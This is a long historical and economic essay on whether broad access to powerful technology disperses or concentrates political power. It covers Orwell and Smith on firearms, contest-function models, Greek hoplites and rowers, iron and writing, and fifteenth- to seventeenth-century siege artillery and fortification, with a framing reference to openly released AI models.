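# Does broad access to powerful technology disperse or concentrate political power? The historical record and the case of open AI

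## The question, and how to measure an answer

Who holds political power in a society depends partly on who can obtain and use its most powerful tools. Historians, economists and political writers have long disagreed about whether wide access to such tools disperses power or concentrates it. The disagreement has revived as supporters of openly released AI models argue that a technology in many hands cannot become one group's instrument of rule. George Orwell gave the best-known general answer in *You and the Atom Bomb*, an essay for the weekly *Tribune* in October 1945. He proposed that ages in which the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make tend to be ages of despotism, whereas when the weapon is cheap and simple, "the common people have a chance".

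Orwell classed tanks, battleships and bombing planes as tyrannical weapons and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones, though he expected exceptions. His main evidence was the musket, which he thought made the American and French revolutions possible because it was fairly efficient and simple enough to make almost anywhere. The breech-loading rifle that followed was more complex, but scores of countries could produce it and it could be smuggled, so Boers, Moroccans and even Tibetans could fight for their independence. By the same rule, he expected the atomic bomb to leave power in fewer hands still because it was very costly.

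Orwell attached a condition to the rule. A simple weapon gives claws to the weak, he wrote, "so long as there is no answer to it". The price of a rifle determines who can enter a fight, but its usefulness in the fight depends on what the other side brings. A weapon that is cheap for rebels is also cheap for the government, which can buy more of them and can buy the answer as well. The rule therefore depends on both the price of the weapon and the strength of the counter to it, so we can infer little from a low price alone.

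Adam Smith had come to nearly the opposite view of the same weapon in Book V of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). A musket cost more than a javelin or a bow. Soldiers could pick up their arrows after practice and reuse them, but the powder they burned in a review was gone. Cannon were expensive to make and heavy to move, and a town needed much costlier walls to hold out against them for even a few weeks. Firearms therefore gave an advantage "to the nation which can best afford that expense". Smith argued that rich nations had found it hard to defend themselves against poor ones in ancient times, and that gunpowder had reversed this.

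Smith and Orwell disagree partly because they compare the musket with different weapons. Smith compared it with the earlier bow and Orwell with the later tank, so both can be right about the price. But they also disagree about what a fighter needs besides the weapon. Smith granted that firearms brought clumsy fighters closer to skilled ones than they had ever been, but he argued that the noise, the smoke and the threat of unseen death made it very hard for troops to keep their order. Battles had come to depend on discipline and prompt obedience, which men learn only by drilling together in large bodies, preferably every day. No private citizen gains by spending most of his time this way in peacetime, so a state has to pay him to do it.

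A technology's complements are the scarce things it needs before it is effective. Drill was a complement of the musket, and other technologies have needed money, fortresses, paper, distribution networks or computing power. Complements explain how one weapon can make individuals more equal and still favour large organisations. Orwell credits the musket with the success of the American Revolution. Smith, writing during the war, thought the American militia might become a match for the British regulars if the fighting lasted another campaign, because a militia that stays in the field long enough turns into a standing army. The militia had muskets from the start, so on his account the months of service change the balance.

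### Access, ownership and control

Access to a technology is broad when many people or groups outside the ruling centre can obtain and use it at a cost they can afford. Ownership means possessing the technology, with the right to keep, sell or withdraw it. Control means deciding what it does. In a feudal army, the great lords largely held all three, because they brought their dependants to war at their own expense and a king who wanted that force had to get it through them. In a standing army, the soldier has daily access to a musket, but the state owns it and an officer decides when it fires.

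An owner can also lose control of something without giving up legal ownership. Smith cites Caesar, whose army destroyed the Roman republic it served, and Cromwell, whose army expelled the Long Parliament. Under the later Roman emperors, the legions on the German and Pannonian frontiers repeatedly backed their own generals as rivals to the emperor. Diocletian or Constantine (Smith's sources disagreed about which) responded by splitting the legions into small garrisons and spreading them across provincial towns. This restored the emperors' control, but the soldiers became tradesmen and in time could no longer stop an invasion.

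Smith held that a standing army cannot endanger liberty where the sovereign is its general and the principal nobility and gentry are its chief officers, because they already hold the most civil authority and have the greatest interest in preserving it. This arrangement protects the constitution from a coup by leaving control of the weapons with the people who already rule, so very few people command the army, however many have carried a musket.

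### Three balances of power

Power is more concentrated when fewer people can make binding decisions and fewer others can block those decisions or remove the people who make them. Dispersal is the reverse. Who these people are depends on the contest, and at least three contests matter in the historical record: a ruler against local lords or other elites, the state against its subjects, and strong states against weak ones. Orwell wrote mainly about the state against the individual and the industrialised country against the "backward" one. He mentioned rulers and lords only when recalling the common view that gunpowder helped the bourgeoisie overthrow feudalism. Smith's conclusion about firearms concerns rich and poor nations.

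A single technology can push these balances in opposite directions. Orwell lists the Abyssinians among the peoples whom rifles helped to fight for independence, which dispersed power from strong states to weak ones. But if the king of a small country issues rifles to a standing army, his lords and subjects have less room to refuse him than before. Smith thought that such an army carries the sovereign's law "through the remotest provinces of the empire", and gave Peter the Great's Russia as his example. Orwell's phrase about giving claws to the weak doesn't settle whether the rifles disperse power in this case, because the king is weak compared with other states but strong compared with his own subjects.

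### What spending buys

Economists who study conflict have a compact way to describe how resources turn into victory. A contest function gives each side's chance of winning from what each side spends. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, took the version that Gordon Tullock had devised for lobbying and related it to combat, elections and lawsuits:

p = x^m / (x^m + y^m)

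Let x be what a state spends on a struggle and y what rebels spend, in the same units. The state wins with probability p and the rebels win with probability 1 − p. The exponent m represents returns to scale, or how strongly a lead in spending improves the chance of winning. The formula implies that the state's odds of winning are (x/y)^m. If the state doubles its spending, its odds double when m is 1, quadruple when m is 2, and rise by only about 40% when m is 0.5. When m is 0, each side has an even chance of winning, whatever either spends. As m grows without limit, the larger spender's chance of winning approaches certainty.

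Now let the state outspend the rebels ten to one.

| Returns to scale (m) | Odds for the state | State wins | Rebels win | Rebels win if they double their outlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% | 24% | 31% |
| 1 | 10 to 1 | 91% | 9% | 17% |
| 2 | 100 to 1 | 99% | 1% | 4% |

The rebels in the table can buy the same musket as the state at the same price, yet their chances range from about one in four down to one in a hundred. Equal access can therefore leave power very unequal. Access lets a group raise y above zero, but the size of y depends on the group's means, and its effect on the group's chances depends on m.

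The value of m also determines whether small purchases are worth making. When m is below 1, returns diminish from the start, so the first few muskets help the most and a scattered, badly funded group gets a lot for its money. When m is above 1, each further unit of effort at first adds more than the one before. At m = 2, this continues until the weaker side spends about 58% as much as the stronger, and rebels who spend far less than that get almost nothing for their money. Orwell's rule about cheap weapons therefore looks most plausible for weapons with low returns to scale, which is a separate property from cheapness.

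With no access at all, y is zero and the state is certain to win, however little it spends. Hirshleifer thought this too harsh for many real conflicts. He proposed another formula, in which the outcome depends on the difference between the two sides' spending instead of the ratio, so a side that spends nothing still has some chance. In one of his examples, the side that values the prize less spends nothing and still gets about 7% of it. He expected this version to fit wars where there are refuges, information is poor and the victor tires. People without muskets may also have pikes, so y is zero only if nothing they have is of any use in the conflict.

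The same framework can include complements, such as military training. *Contest Functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2012) describes a variant that multiplies each side's term by a weight for how well that side turns effort into success. If the state has a weight of three and the rebels have a weight of one, because only the state's troops drill, the state wins 75% of the time at equal spending, whatever the value of m.

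A long rivalry can work out differently from a single fight. Hirshleifer argued in *The Paradox of Power* (1991) that poorer contenders have reason to spend a larger share of their resources on fighting, so a state with ten times the wealth of its opponents may not outspend them ten to one. The richer side's lead grows only when m, which he came to call decisiveness, is high enough. But in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (2000), he noted that each success makes the next one easier, so one contender is likely to dominate unless decisiveness is fairly low. His *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995) sets a stricter condition, under which independent rivals survive side by side only if returns to fighting effort diminish strongly and incomes stay above a minimum. On this theory, a technology that raises m is dangerous to small powers even if they can all afford it.

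All these percentages are illustrations. Economists rarely measure m because, as Jia and colleagues explain, they cannot observe effort directly and have no good way to add morale, intelligence and logistics to a count of men or money. Effort also responds to how the contest is going, which makes it hard to separate cause from effect. In one of the few attempts, *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, Hwang (2009) estimated m at about 0.70 from 315 European battles of the seventeenth century and about 3.42 from 188 engagements of the Second World War. For otherwise equal armies, a two-to-one advantage would then win about 62% of the time in the earlier period and 91% in the later. However, the two estimates use different inputs (numbers of troops in one case, a ratio of combat power in the other), and neither input is spending. Both estimates also come from clashes between organised armies,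 so they are weak evidence about a state facing its own subjects.

Hwang's seventeenth-century estimate of m, 0.70, is hard to reconcile with another line of research. *The Concept of "Military Economies of Scale"* (1993) argues that ancient and medieval armies gained no extra advantage from size, because only the front ranks could fight. Once every soldier can fire on every enemy soldier, an army's capability grows with the square of its numbers, and by 1700 all modern armies could gain this advantage. If odds of victory followed capability, m would be about 2. The two may be compatible, because headcounts leave out drill and position, and commanders who expect to lose try to avoid battle, so the most lopsided encounters may be missing from the data. But it would be rash to put a firm number on m for any period before 1900.

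A side can also win battles and still lose the war. *On the Economic Mechanics of Warfare* (Vandenbroucke, 2024) models war as mutual attrition that ends when one side can no longer fight or when its losses create enough political pressure to make it quit. A weak side with a high tolerance for loss can outlast an opponent it could never destroy, and a contest function whose only input is spending does not account for this.

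### Problems of evidence

History can only partly settle what the formula leaves open, because states choose which technologies to adopt. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) models elites who block an innovation because it would make their own replacement more likely. In the model, elites are unlikely to do this when political competition is intense or when they are so entrenched that they have little to fear. Ottoman rulers readily adopted firearms but objected to the printing press, and *Guns and Books* (Cosgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2009) explains both decisions by the prospect of revolt. Guns lowered what a rebel could expect to gain, while the press threatened to raise it by undermining the religious authorities who gave the ruler legitimacy. According to their later article, *The political economy of mass printing* (2012), the state took almost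 three centuries to sanction printing in Ottoman Turkish.

If rulers admit the technologies that suit them, the technologies in wide official use will tend to be those that strengthened rulers, and a historian who counts cases will overstate how often technology concentrates power. The Ottoman state allowed the printing press only after other sources of legitimacy had emerged, so any mild effect the press had after that is not evidence of how it would have worked two centuries earlier. Scholars disagree about how far rulers can choose technologies in this way. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Introduction to Comparative Politics* (2022) set out three positions: rulers suppress threatening technologies, face a dilemma over them, or see them redistribute power. The slides use the printing press as an example of all three.

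Defeated polities also leave few records. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, points out that by the early fourteenth century sovereign territorial states were only one of several new political forms in Europe, alongside city-states and leagues of cities. Territorial states won, and much of the evidence about why comes from their archives and their successors' historians. Smith faced the same problem in explaining the fall of Carthage, whose own histories are lost. Failed revolts leave even fewer records. A village that hid weapons but decided not to revolt appears in no list of battles, so the surviving record covers groups strong enough to fight better than those whom weapons never helped.

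Finally, several causes usually change together. Spruyt's new kinds of state arose as money replaced local barter and trade reached further afield. This gave rulers new revenue to compete for in the same centuries that gunpowder weapons spread. Smith, despite his interest in firearms, wrote that "many different causes" made defence more expensive. One was manufacturing, since a blacksmith or weaver who goes to war earns nothing while he is away and the public has to support him. If a king in 1600 was stronger than his predecessor in 1400, the reason may be cannon, taxes, trade or some mixture that no one can now separate. Comparing societies helps somewhat. If two adopted the same weapon at about the same time and their politics then diverged, the weapon alone cannot explain the difference, and the complements are the natural place to look.

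## Iron, armed citizens and writing before gunpowder

The hundreds of small cities in ancient Greece shared a language and fought with much the same weapons, yet a few rich families governed some of them, a king or tyrant governed others, and in Athens every male citizen could vote. Aristotle's *Politics*, written in the fourth century BC, attributes much of this variety to the kind of fighters each city relied on. According to Book VI, a strong oligarchy is likely where the land suits cavalry, because the inhabitants depend on horsemen for their safety and "only rich men can afford to keep horses". Heavy infantry goes with a second, broader form of oligarchy, because armour also suited the rich better than the poor. Light-armed troops and navies are "wholly democratic".

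Like Orwell, Aristotle starts from the price of weapons, but he also considers whom the city depends on. People whose service a city can't replace can withhold it, which gives rulers a reason to offer them a say in government. Stasavage (2020) argues in *The Decline and Rise of Democracy* that rulers offered political rights when they needed many fighters and couldn't adequately compel them to serve. Sociologists have measured this need by the military participation ratio, the share of a population that serves in or is needed for its armed forces.

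Stasavage looked for the pattern in the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, a set of 186 societies that anthropologists use for comparison. He found that councils shared in governing about twice as often where warriors had great prestige as where they had no particular prestige. He thinks the councils and the prestige were both ways to seal the same bargain between rulers and warriors, and he doesn't conclude that the prestige produced the councils.

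Aristotle also expected the poor to win some of these disputes by force, because light troops could outmanoeuvre horsemen and heavy infantry in civil fighting. He warned that an oligarchy which recruits light troops from the lower classes is arming its own opponents, and advised oligarchs to train their own sons as light troops. This advice is close to Smith's condition for a safe standing army.

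### Hoplites and rowers

Hoplites were heavy infantrymen who fought in a close formation called the phalanx. Each carried a large round shield and a thrusting spear, and usually bought his own equipment. A farmer with a reasonable plot could afford it, but many poorer citizens could not. In Book IV, Aristotle says that horsemen ran the first Greek states after the kings, because heavy infantry was useless without discipline and the early Greeks knew nothing of tactics. As cities grew and came to rely on their infantry, more people gained a share in government.

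Historians disagree about whether events happened in that order. In the traditional account, hoplite equipment appeared around 700 BC, middling farmers filled the phalanx, and their new importance helped them break the aristocrats' hold on government. Anthony Snodgrass objected in *The Hoplite Reform and History* (1965) that Greeks adopted the equipment piece by piece over about a century, that aristocrats were among the first to wear it, and that farmers were probably reluctant recruits. Victor Davis Hanson began his explanation with the farmers in *The Other Greeks* (1995), arguing that their independence on the land shaped both the fighting and the politics. Hans van Wees argued in *Greek Warfare* (2004) that the classic phalanx took much longer to develop and may not have appeared until the fifth century BC.

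If van Wees is right, Athens widened participation before it had the formation that supposedly forced it to. The causation could even run the other way, since men who already had a stake in the city may have been more willing to hold their place in the line. The evidence is mostly painted pots, armour left in graves and temples, and scraps of poetry, so historians may never settle which came first.

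The dates fit better in the case of Athenian rowers. In about 483 BC, the Athenians spent a windfall from their silver mines on warships called triremes. A trireme needed 170 rowers, so a fleet of 200 needed 34,000, more than the city's hoplite class could supply. The fleet helped defeat Persia at Salamis three years later. Over the next few decades, the Athenians took most powers away from an old aristocratic council and began paying jurors, which let poor men serve. According to Stasavage's summary, even an anonymous critic of the democracy, known as the Old Oligarch, conceded that if the masses had to row the ships, they should be able to speak in the assembly and hold paid office.

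But the reforms of Cleisthenes, which most historians treat as the start of Athenian democracy, date from 508 BC, about 25 years before the big fleet. The navy can therefore explain only why democracy went further. The best evidence that rowers had leverage comes from 411 BC, when oligarchs seized power in Athens while the fleet was at Samos. The crews refused to recognise the new government and chose their own generals, and the regime fell within months. In 404 BC, after Sparta had destroyed the fleet, another oligarchy took power with Spartan support. Athens no longer had crews who could resist it, but armed exiles overthrew it the following year.

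The trireme fits badly with Orwell's rule. It was among the most expensive weapons in Greece, the city owned it, and rich citizens paid for much of its upkeep. Poor Athenians still gained from it because it was useless without their labour, which was scarce. But rowers did not always gain political power. Resident foreigners and slaves also rowed but rarely received citizenship for it, and Corinth kept a large fleet under an oligarchy for most of the fifth century. The Athenian fleet also concentrated power among the Greek cities, since Athens used it to collect tribute from weaker cities and punish those that tried to leave its alliance.

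### Sparta and Macedon

Sparta had the most admired hoplites in Greece and one of the harshest systems of subjection. Its full citizens trained together for war and had a vote in the assembly. They could spend their lives this way because helots, an unfree population that greatly outnumbered them, were forced to farm their land. Smith emphasised the same kind of training as the complement to muskets.

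Herodotus reports that 35,000 lightly armed helots accompanied 5,000 Spartan citizens to the battle of Plataea in 479 BC. On Aristotle's theory, light troops in such numbers should have been able to demand concessions. According to Thucydides, Sparta once invited helots who thought they had served best in war to come forward, picked out about 2,000, crowned them as if to free them, and then secretly killed them. The Spartans reasoned that the men with the most spirit were the most likely to rebel. Military service shifts power only if those who serve can act together afterwards. The helots had arms and had proved useful, but the citizens could break up any attempt they made to organise.

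Philip II, who ruled Macedon from 359 to 336 BC, recruited peasants and gave them a pike about five metres long and lighter armour than a hoplite wore. Men too poor to equip themselves as hoplites could then fight in the front line. Philip could pay and drill them all year because he controlled rich gold mines. The new infantry made him less dependent on his nobles, who had supplied the cavalry, and helped him defeat Athens and Thebes in 338 BC. In 322 BC, after beating the Athenian fleet, the Macedonians restricted Athenian citizenship to men with at least 2,000 drachmas of property, which excluded thousands of the poor.

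Macedonian soldiers did have some leverage. In 326 BC, the army of Philip's son Alexander refused to march further into India, and he turned back. But the soldiers gained no lasting right to make such decisions. Philip had weakened the lords by arming their social inferiors, which mainly benefited the crown.

### Iron and the size of states

Bronze is mostly copper with some tin, and the two metals rarely occur together. A palace that controlled the long trade routes could therefore control much of the weapons supply. Iron ore is common. The archaeologist V. Gordon Childe argued in *What Happened in History* (1942) that cheap iron democratised farming, industry and war. That argument does not establish that iron destroyed the palace states of the eastern Mediterranean.

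The dates do not support this. ACOUP's *Collections* (2026), a series of essays on ancient and military history, dates the destruction of sites associated with their collapse to between about 1220 and 1170 BC, and notes that many places in the supposed path of destruction escaped. Iron did not become the usual metal for weapons in the region until a century or more later, so at most it made the old monopoly harder to rebuild.

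New rulers found other ways to control armies with iron weapons. Excavators found about 160 tonnes of iron in the palace of the Assyrian king Sargon II, who ruled in the late eighth century BC. Persia then built a far larger empire than Assyria's. In 117 BC, the Han emperor Wu made iron production a state monopoly. Chinese producers cast iron in large furnaces that needed fuel, capital and many workers, so officials could take over the furnaces without controlling every source of ore.

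Rome's history is more mixed. Its early citizens supplied their own arms, and later Roman writers said that the common people won their own magistrates, the tribunes, by walking out when the city needed soldiers. If the story is true, it clearly fits Aristotle's bargain. But votes in the main military assembly were weighted heavily towards the rich. The republic's armies went on to subdue most of the Mediterranean, and by the end of the first century BC one man commanded them.

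A few well-known empires could be a biased sample. *Rise of the war machines* (Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues, 2021) studied military technology across nearly 10,000 years using Seshat, a databank of past societies. It covers 373 polities (independent communities of any size, from villages to empires) in 35 regions, each about 100 by 100 kilometres. The team recorded which of 46 military technologies each polity used, including particular metals, weapons, armour, animals and fortifications. They combined these into a score, then tried to predict each region's score from conditions a century earlier.

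The spread of iron and cavalry, world population and a region's closeness to the Silk Roads all strongly predicted later gains in other military technology. The size of a polity and the sophistication of its government had no detectable effect. Arabia, for example, had adopted much of the Eurasian range of weapons by about 300 CE, centuries before it became the seat of an empire. Over periods this long, rulers apparently had little power to keep new weapons from small societies, so selective adoption is less of a problem for this evidence than for the evidence from the Ottoman press.

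The 2021 study explains the weapons, and its sequel, *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022), tests their effect on states. It compared 17 possible causes of larger and more complex polities, in more than 100,000 combinations. The joint spread of iron and cavalry was the strongest predictor of a polity's scale, the number of levels in its hierarchy and the specialisation of its government. Agriculture also mattered. The measure of scale combines population, territory and the size of the largest settlement. In the fitted equation, the arrival of both iron and cavalry adds 0.32 to this measure on a logarithmic scale in the first century, roughly a doubling, and growth then continues before levelling off.

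In each major region of Eurasia, empires of more than 3 million square kilometres arose three or four centuries after cavalry appeared. The gap between the arrival of iron and the rise of such empires varied much more, so Turchin and colleagues think cavalry predicts them better. This partly supports Aristotle, because horses were expensive to keep in farming country. They were cheaper to keep on the steppe, where grass was plentiful and stateless herders invented mounted warfare, while Chinese governments went to great lengths to obtain enough of them.

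These results mainly concern the balance between strong and weak states. Territory and layers of officials don't measure who could refuse a ruler's orders, so the Roman republic and the Persian monarchy both count as large and complex. The method also shows only that iron and cavalry came before the growth, and something unmeasured could have caused both.

Iron did not produce empires everywhere. Thurston's *Reversals of fortune* describes forms of participatory government that developed across Iron Age Europe, perhaps in reaction to the autocracies of the Bronze Age. Most of these societies had iron but not the scribes and tax officials who served the kings of Assyria and Persia.

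### Writing and the tax register

Writing began in Mesopotamia in the late fourth millennium BC, and most of the earliest tablets are accounts of grain, animals and labour. A ruler without records has to rely on what local people say about their harvest. He may demand too little and lose revenue, or demand so much that they revolt or leave. With a register of fields and households, he can set a tax in advance, find out who hasn't paid, check whether his collectors are stealing and locate recruits.

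Stasavage builds his account of early government on this problem of information. He defines "early democracy" as rule shared with a council or assembly whose members did not owe their places to the ruler. These councils told rulers how much tax people could afford and helped collect it. A bureaucracy let rulers give both jobs to subordinates they had chosen themselves. Writing was the most important skill a bureaucracy needed, because it let officials communicate over distance and keep records. Geometry helped them survey fields, and knowledge of soils helped them tax good land more heavily. Stasavage argues that technical progress therefore weakened early democracy, and that Europe's backwardness in these skills helped preserve it.

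One test compares places by how much potential harvests vary within them. Where they vary a great deal, an outsider finds it hard to guess how much tax anyone can pay. Ahmed and Stasavage (2020), in *Origins of Early Democracy*, argued that rulers in such places would need councils more, and looked for that correlation in the cross-cultural sample. In his book, Stasavage separates societies with bureaucrats from those without. Societies with councils had considerably more variable land than those without councils, but this difference almost disappeared where there were bureaucrats. We would expect this if officials could replace councils as a source of information.

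Rulers also collected very different amounts. According to a review of *The Decline and Rise of Democracy* (2022), governments at their height took 10% of annual output in Song China and 7% in the Abbasid caliphate, while medieval European rulers took barely 1%.

The effect of writing is hard to separate from the conditions that accompanied it. Stasavage also argues that people who could easily move away had more influence over their rulers. Among the Native American societies in one of his datasets, more than three-quarters of those with between 0.2 and 1 person per square mile had councils, and none of those with more than 25 did. Societies with scribes tended to be densely settled and intensively farmed, so their subjects may have lost influence partly because they had nowhere else to go.

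*State formation across cultures and the role of grain* (Opie and Atkinson, 2025) provides better evidence about the order of events. It maps social traits onto a family tree of the world's languages to estimate which traits tended to appear first. Of the societies that levied taxes, 40% had writing, compared with 9% of those that did not levy them. In its model, societies adopted writing only after they had begun to tax. States were then much more likely to emerge where writing existed (a transition rate of 0.17, compared with 0.02 without it), and established states did not lose it. However, the tax data cover only 83 societies, and the model is unreliable for traits that neighbours borrow from each other. Six of the 27 states in the sample had no writing. The Inca, who governed the largest empire in the Americas, kept their accounts on knotted cords.

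### Easier scripts and more readers

Palace scribes used the first Greek writing system almost entirely for administration. It had nearly 90 signs for syllables and others for goods. Chen and Ioannides (2023) note that it disappeared around 1200 BC along with the administrations that used it, and that centuries passed before Greeks wrote again. The script did not survive those administrations because few people could read it and those few worked for the palaces.

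Writing returned in the eighth century BC as an alphabet of about two dozen letters, adapted from Phoenician. Some of the earliest surviving examples are verses and owners' names scratched on cups and jugs. Cities soon carved laws on stone, where anyone who could read could check what a magistrate was supposed to do. Athenians also voted to exile politicians by scratching names on pieces of pottery, a procedure called ostracism. This required little schooling, and someone else could write the name for the voter. Archaeologists found about 190 pieces with the name of Themistocles, the politician behind the fleet, in the handwriting of only about fourteen people. Organisers had apparently prepared them to hand out to voters.

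Easy scripts also served kings. Aramaic, which descended from Phoenician and had only 22 letters, became the administrative script of the Persian empire from Egypt to Central Asia. A simpler script made it easier to train officials as well as citizens. China kept a difficult script, but standardising it in the third century BC strengthened the bureaucracy and improved communication across a large area, according to *Review of The Decline and Rise of Democracy* (Richardson, 2023). Before printing, long texts had to be copied by hand, which greatly limited how much people outside government had to read, even where an alphabet made reading easier to learn.

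Stasavage suggests that the effect of a bureaucracy depends on whether it arrives before or after councils. People who already meet regularly to make decisions can supervise officials and use their records. Athens had its assembly before it kept extensive written accounts, and citizens then used those accounts to audit magistrates leaving office. In the Middle East, the Arab conquerors of the seventh century brought customs of consultation, but they took over lands where Persian and Byzantine officials already knew how to assess and collect taxes. The caliphs kept the officials, and the revenue they collected left the caliphs with less and less need to consult anyone.

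## Siege artillery and the growth of European states, 1400 to 1700

Medieval European kings had few officials like those who let the caliphs tax without consulting anyone, so they depended on lords and towns for soldiers and money. Many of these had walls that a royal army could not break quickly, and a baron who thought the king had cheated him could withdraw to his castle and wait. Cannon removed much of this protection in the fifteenth century. A new kind of fortress restored it in the sixteenth, but few barons or towns could afford one.

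### Castles and the first cannon

Scholars disagree about how private castles affected royal power. Cappelen and Hariri (2022) treat them as a threat that kings had to remove, and use the share of castles in royal hands to measure how far a king had monopolised force. Desierto and Koyama (2026), in *Castles*, argue that private castles helped kings to build large realms. In their model, each baron pledges his resources to the king in return for a share in the realm. The king may later break his word and the baron may rebel, but a rebel keeps only what he can defend, which is his castle and whatever lies in or near it. The king has more to lose by cheating barons with strong castles, so those barons are more willing to join him.

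On either account, a castle let its owner refuse the king, as long as it could survive a siege of a few months. Town walls gave townspeople similar protection. *Conflict Technology as a Catalyst of State Formation* (Mangini and Petroff, 2022) reports that medieval armies often besieged walled towns but seldom took them, and that most of those that fell did so because of a revolt inside. Builders made the walls tall to keep soldiers out, and thin because extra thickness would have wasted stone. A town generally needed its lord's permission to build a wall, because a wall made revolt easier.

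Access to gunpowder weapons was fairly broad from early on. The recipe for powder circulated among European scholars after 1300. Peifer's *Transfer of Military and Naval Technology 1325–1650* describes how free cities in Germany and Italy led the way in buying cannon for defence. Craftsmen who cast church bells could also cast bronze guns, and skilled gunners worked for whoever paid them. A catalogue based largely on museum collections lists 422 artillery makers in 129 European cities.

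For about a century the new weapons changed little, because they did no more damage than the trebuchet, a large mechanical sling. Then the price of powder halved in the last decades of the fourteenth century. In the 1420s, makers learned to form it into grains, which burned with more force and kept better. Gunsmiths lengthened barrels, which improved range and accuracy, and gunners later changed from stone balls to iron ones. In the 1430s and 1440s, French armies took in weeks English-held towns that might once have held out for months. *State Capacity and Military Conflict* (Gennaioli and Voth, 2012) gives the example of Monte San Giovanni, a fortress in the kingdom of Naples that had withstood sieges of up to seven years. In the 1490s, the guns of Charles VIII of France breached its walls within hours.

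The Ottoman siege of Constantinople in 1453 gave Europeans the most famous demonstration of siege artillery. The Ottomans brought up to 70 cannon, fired more than 5,000 shots in 53 days and broke through land walls that no besieger had breached in a thousand years. Their guns were no better than western ones, and Europeans had cast some of them, but the Ottomans had learned to aim several guns at one point and keep firing so that the defenders couldn't make repairs.

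Tchaouchev (2025), in *Learning When to Fight*, tested whether news of the fall of Constantinople in 1453 changed behaviour in western and central Europe. He collected 357 sieges there between 1443 and 1463, and used the cost of travel from Constantinople to estimate how soon each diocese would have heard detailed reports. Between the decade before 1453 and the decade after, the number of sieges fell in places that heard sooner, relative to more distant places. He thinks defenders who knew what cannon could do were more likely to surrender on terms. At Bamburgh Castle in England in 1464, the besieging commander displayed his guns and threatened to execute one member of the garrison for every shot he had to fire at the wall.

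The result may have other causes. Italy is relatively close to Constantinople, and its main powers made peace with each other in 1454. Tchaouchev's tests count against the idea that Europeans had simply stopped fighting each other to face the Ottomans, but the record covers only twenty years of sieges. If he is right, the number of sieges could fall even as attackers gained an advantage, because a town that surrenders at the sight of a siege train also loses its independence.

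Many towns could afford a few cannon, but far fewer could afford a siege train, with dozens of guns, the powder and shot to fire them for weeks, and the animals and crews to move them. Peifer concludes that power moved towards those who could afford one. The dukes of Burgundy used siege trains to hold down the towns of Flanders, and Ferdinand and Isabella used theirs to take the cities of Granada one after another between 1482 and 1492. The Ottomans, the Safavids in Persia and the Mughals in India also built strong states with artillery. But a siege train was less useful in open battle. The Burgundians had one of the best in Europe when Swiss infantry, armed largely with pikes, beat them three times in 1476 and 1477 and killed their duke.

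### The answer to cannon and its price

By about 1525, Italian engineers had found an effective defence, which historians call the *trace italienne*. Its low, thick walls were backed with earth, so they absorbed cannon fire instead of shattering. Angular bastions projected from the walls so that the defenders' guns could cover every approach, and a wide ditch kept attackers at a distance. Armies usually had to surround such a place and starve it out, which could take months. Roger Boyle, a British soldier, wrote in the 1670s that commanders now fought twenty sieges for every battle.

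Defenders had recovered the advantage, but only if they could pay for the new fortifications. Siena began building them in 1553, when Florence threatened it. On Mangini and Petroff's account, the city had the walls up before the Florentine army arrived but had spent so much that it could not hire enough mercenaries to man them. It surrendered in 1555 and soon passed to the ruler of Florence. Antwerp, one of the richest cities in Europe, finished the walls it began in 1542, but the cost permanently strained its finances and left it less able to defend itself in the religious conflicts of the 1560s.

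Towns had to keep spending on their fortifications after building them, because gunners kept improving their weapons and the defences had to be modified in response. Some fortifications became obsolete before they were finished. A town also had to pay for a garrison and for guns for the bastions. These added expenses explain why Siena could have the best defensive technology of its time and still lose.

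### Why size made defence cheaper

A large state could spread these costs because it did not have to fortify every town. Suppose that towns of equal size lie on a square grid, with k towns along each side, and that an invader must take a border town before he can reach the interior. The state then has k² towns, of which 4k − 4 lie on the border. The share on the border falls from 89% (8 of 9) when k is 3 to 36% (36 of 100) when k is 10 and 19% (76 of 400) when k is 20.

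If a fortress costs ten years of a town's spare revenue, a town on its own pays the full ten years, while each town's share is 3.6 years in the state of 100 towns and 1.9 years in the state of 400. Mergers save money for the same reason. Four separate states of 100 towns need 144 fortresses between them, but if they join into a single square they need only 76, because the other 68 guarded borders that the merger removed.

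The grid leaves out mountains, rivers and the irregular shapes of real states, and it depends on border fortresses stopping invaders. Mangini and Petroff think they usually did in this period. Invaders had little reason to march past towns, because they wanted to capture them for their taxes and supplies, and a garrison left in the rear could attack the invaders later.

The arithmetic would work equally well for an alliance, so it cannot by itself explain why towns gave up their independence. Mangini and Petroff argue that towns in an alliance have good reasons not to pay, whereas a state can tax them. In the largest square above, 324 of the 400 towns lie in the interior, where the border protects them whether or not they contribute. A rich interior town may also prefer to build its own walls. As the alliance grows, defence becomes cheaper per town, but more members can leave others to pay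 for it.

Leagues of towns had this problem. The Hanseatic League, an association of northern trading cities, took territory from Denmark in the fourteenth century and later gave it up because no member wanted to pay for its defence. In the Dutch Republic, Delft stopped its neighbour The Hague from building walls because it feared a stronger rival. When a Spanish army approached, Delft proposed burning The Hague down so that the enemy couldn't occupy it.

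### Evidence from 6,000 towns

Mangini and Petroff tested their explanation with a historical map of 6,378 fortified towns between central France and the Polish-Russian border. The map shows what type of defences each town had and in which of four periods they were built. They combined it with records of state borders at five-year intervals and took 1450 as the start of effective siege artillery.

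Town walls built after 1450 were closer to the nearest border, relative to their distance from the centre of the state, than earlier walls had been. By the same measure, towns with full bastions, the most expensive type, were closer to borders than towns with simpler earth-backed walls. Medieval towns had been more likely to build walls if there was limestone nearby, since stone was expensive to move, but this link weakened after 1450. Both results fit a change from towns building the walls they could afford to states building walls where they needed protection.

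For the second part of the test, on absorption, Mangini and Petroff divided the map into half-degree cells and measured the length of political border that disappeared from each. The average was 49 km between 1190 and 1450 and 87 km between 1450 and 1790. The later period is 80 years longer, so the yearly rate rose by only about a third. Cells that at some point acquired an artillery-proof wall lost substantially more border than other cells, but only after 1600.

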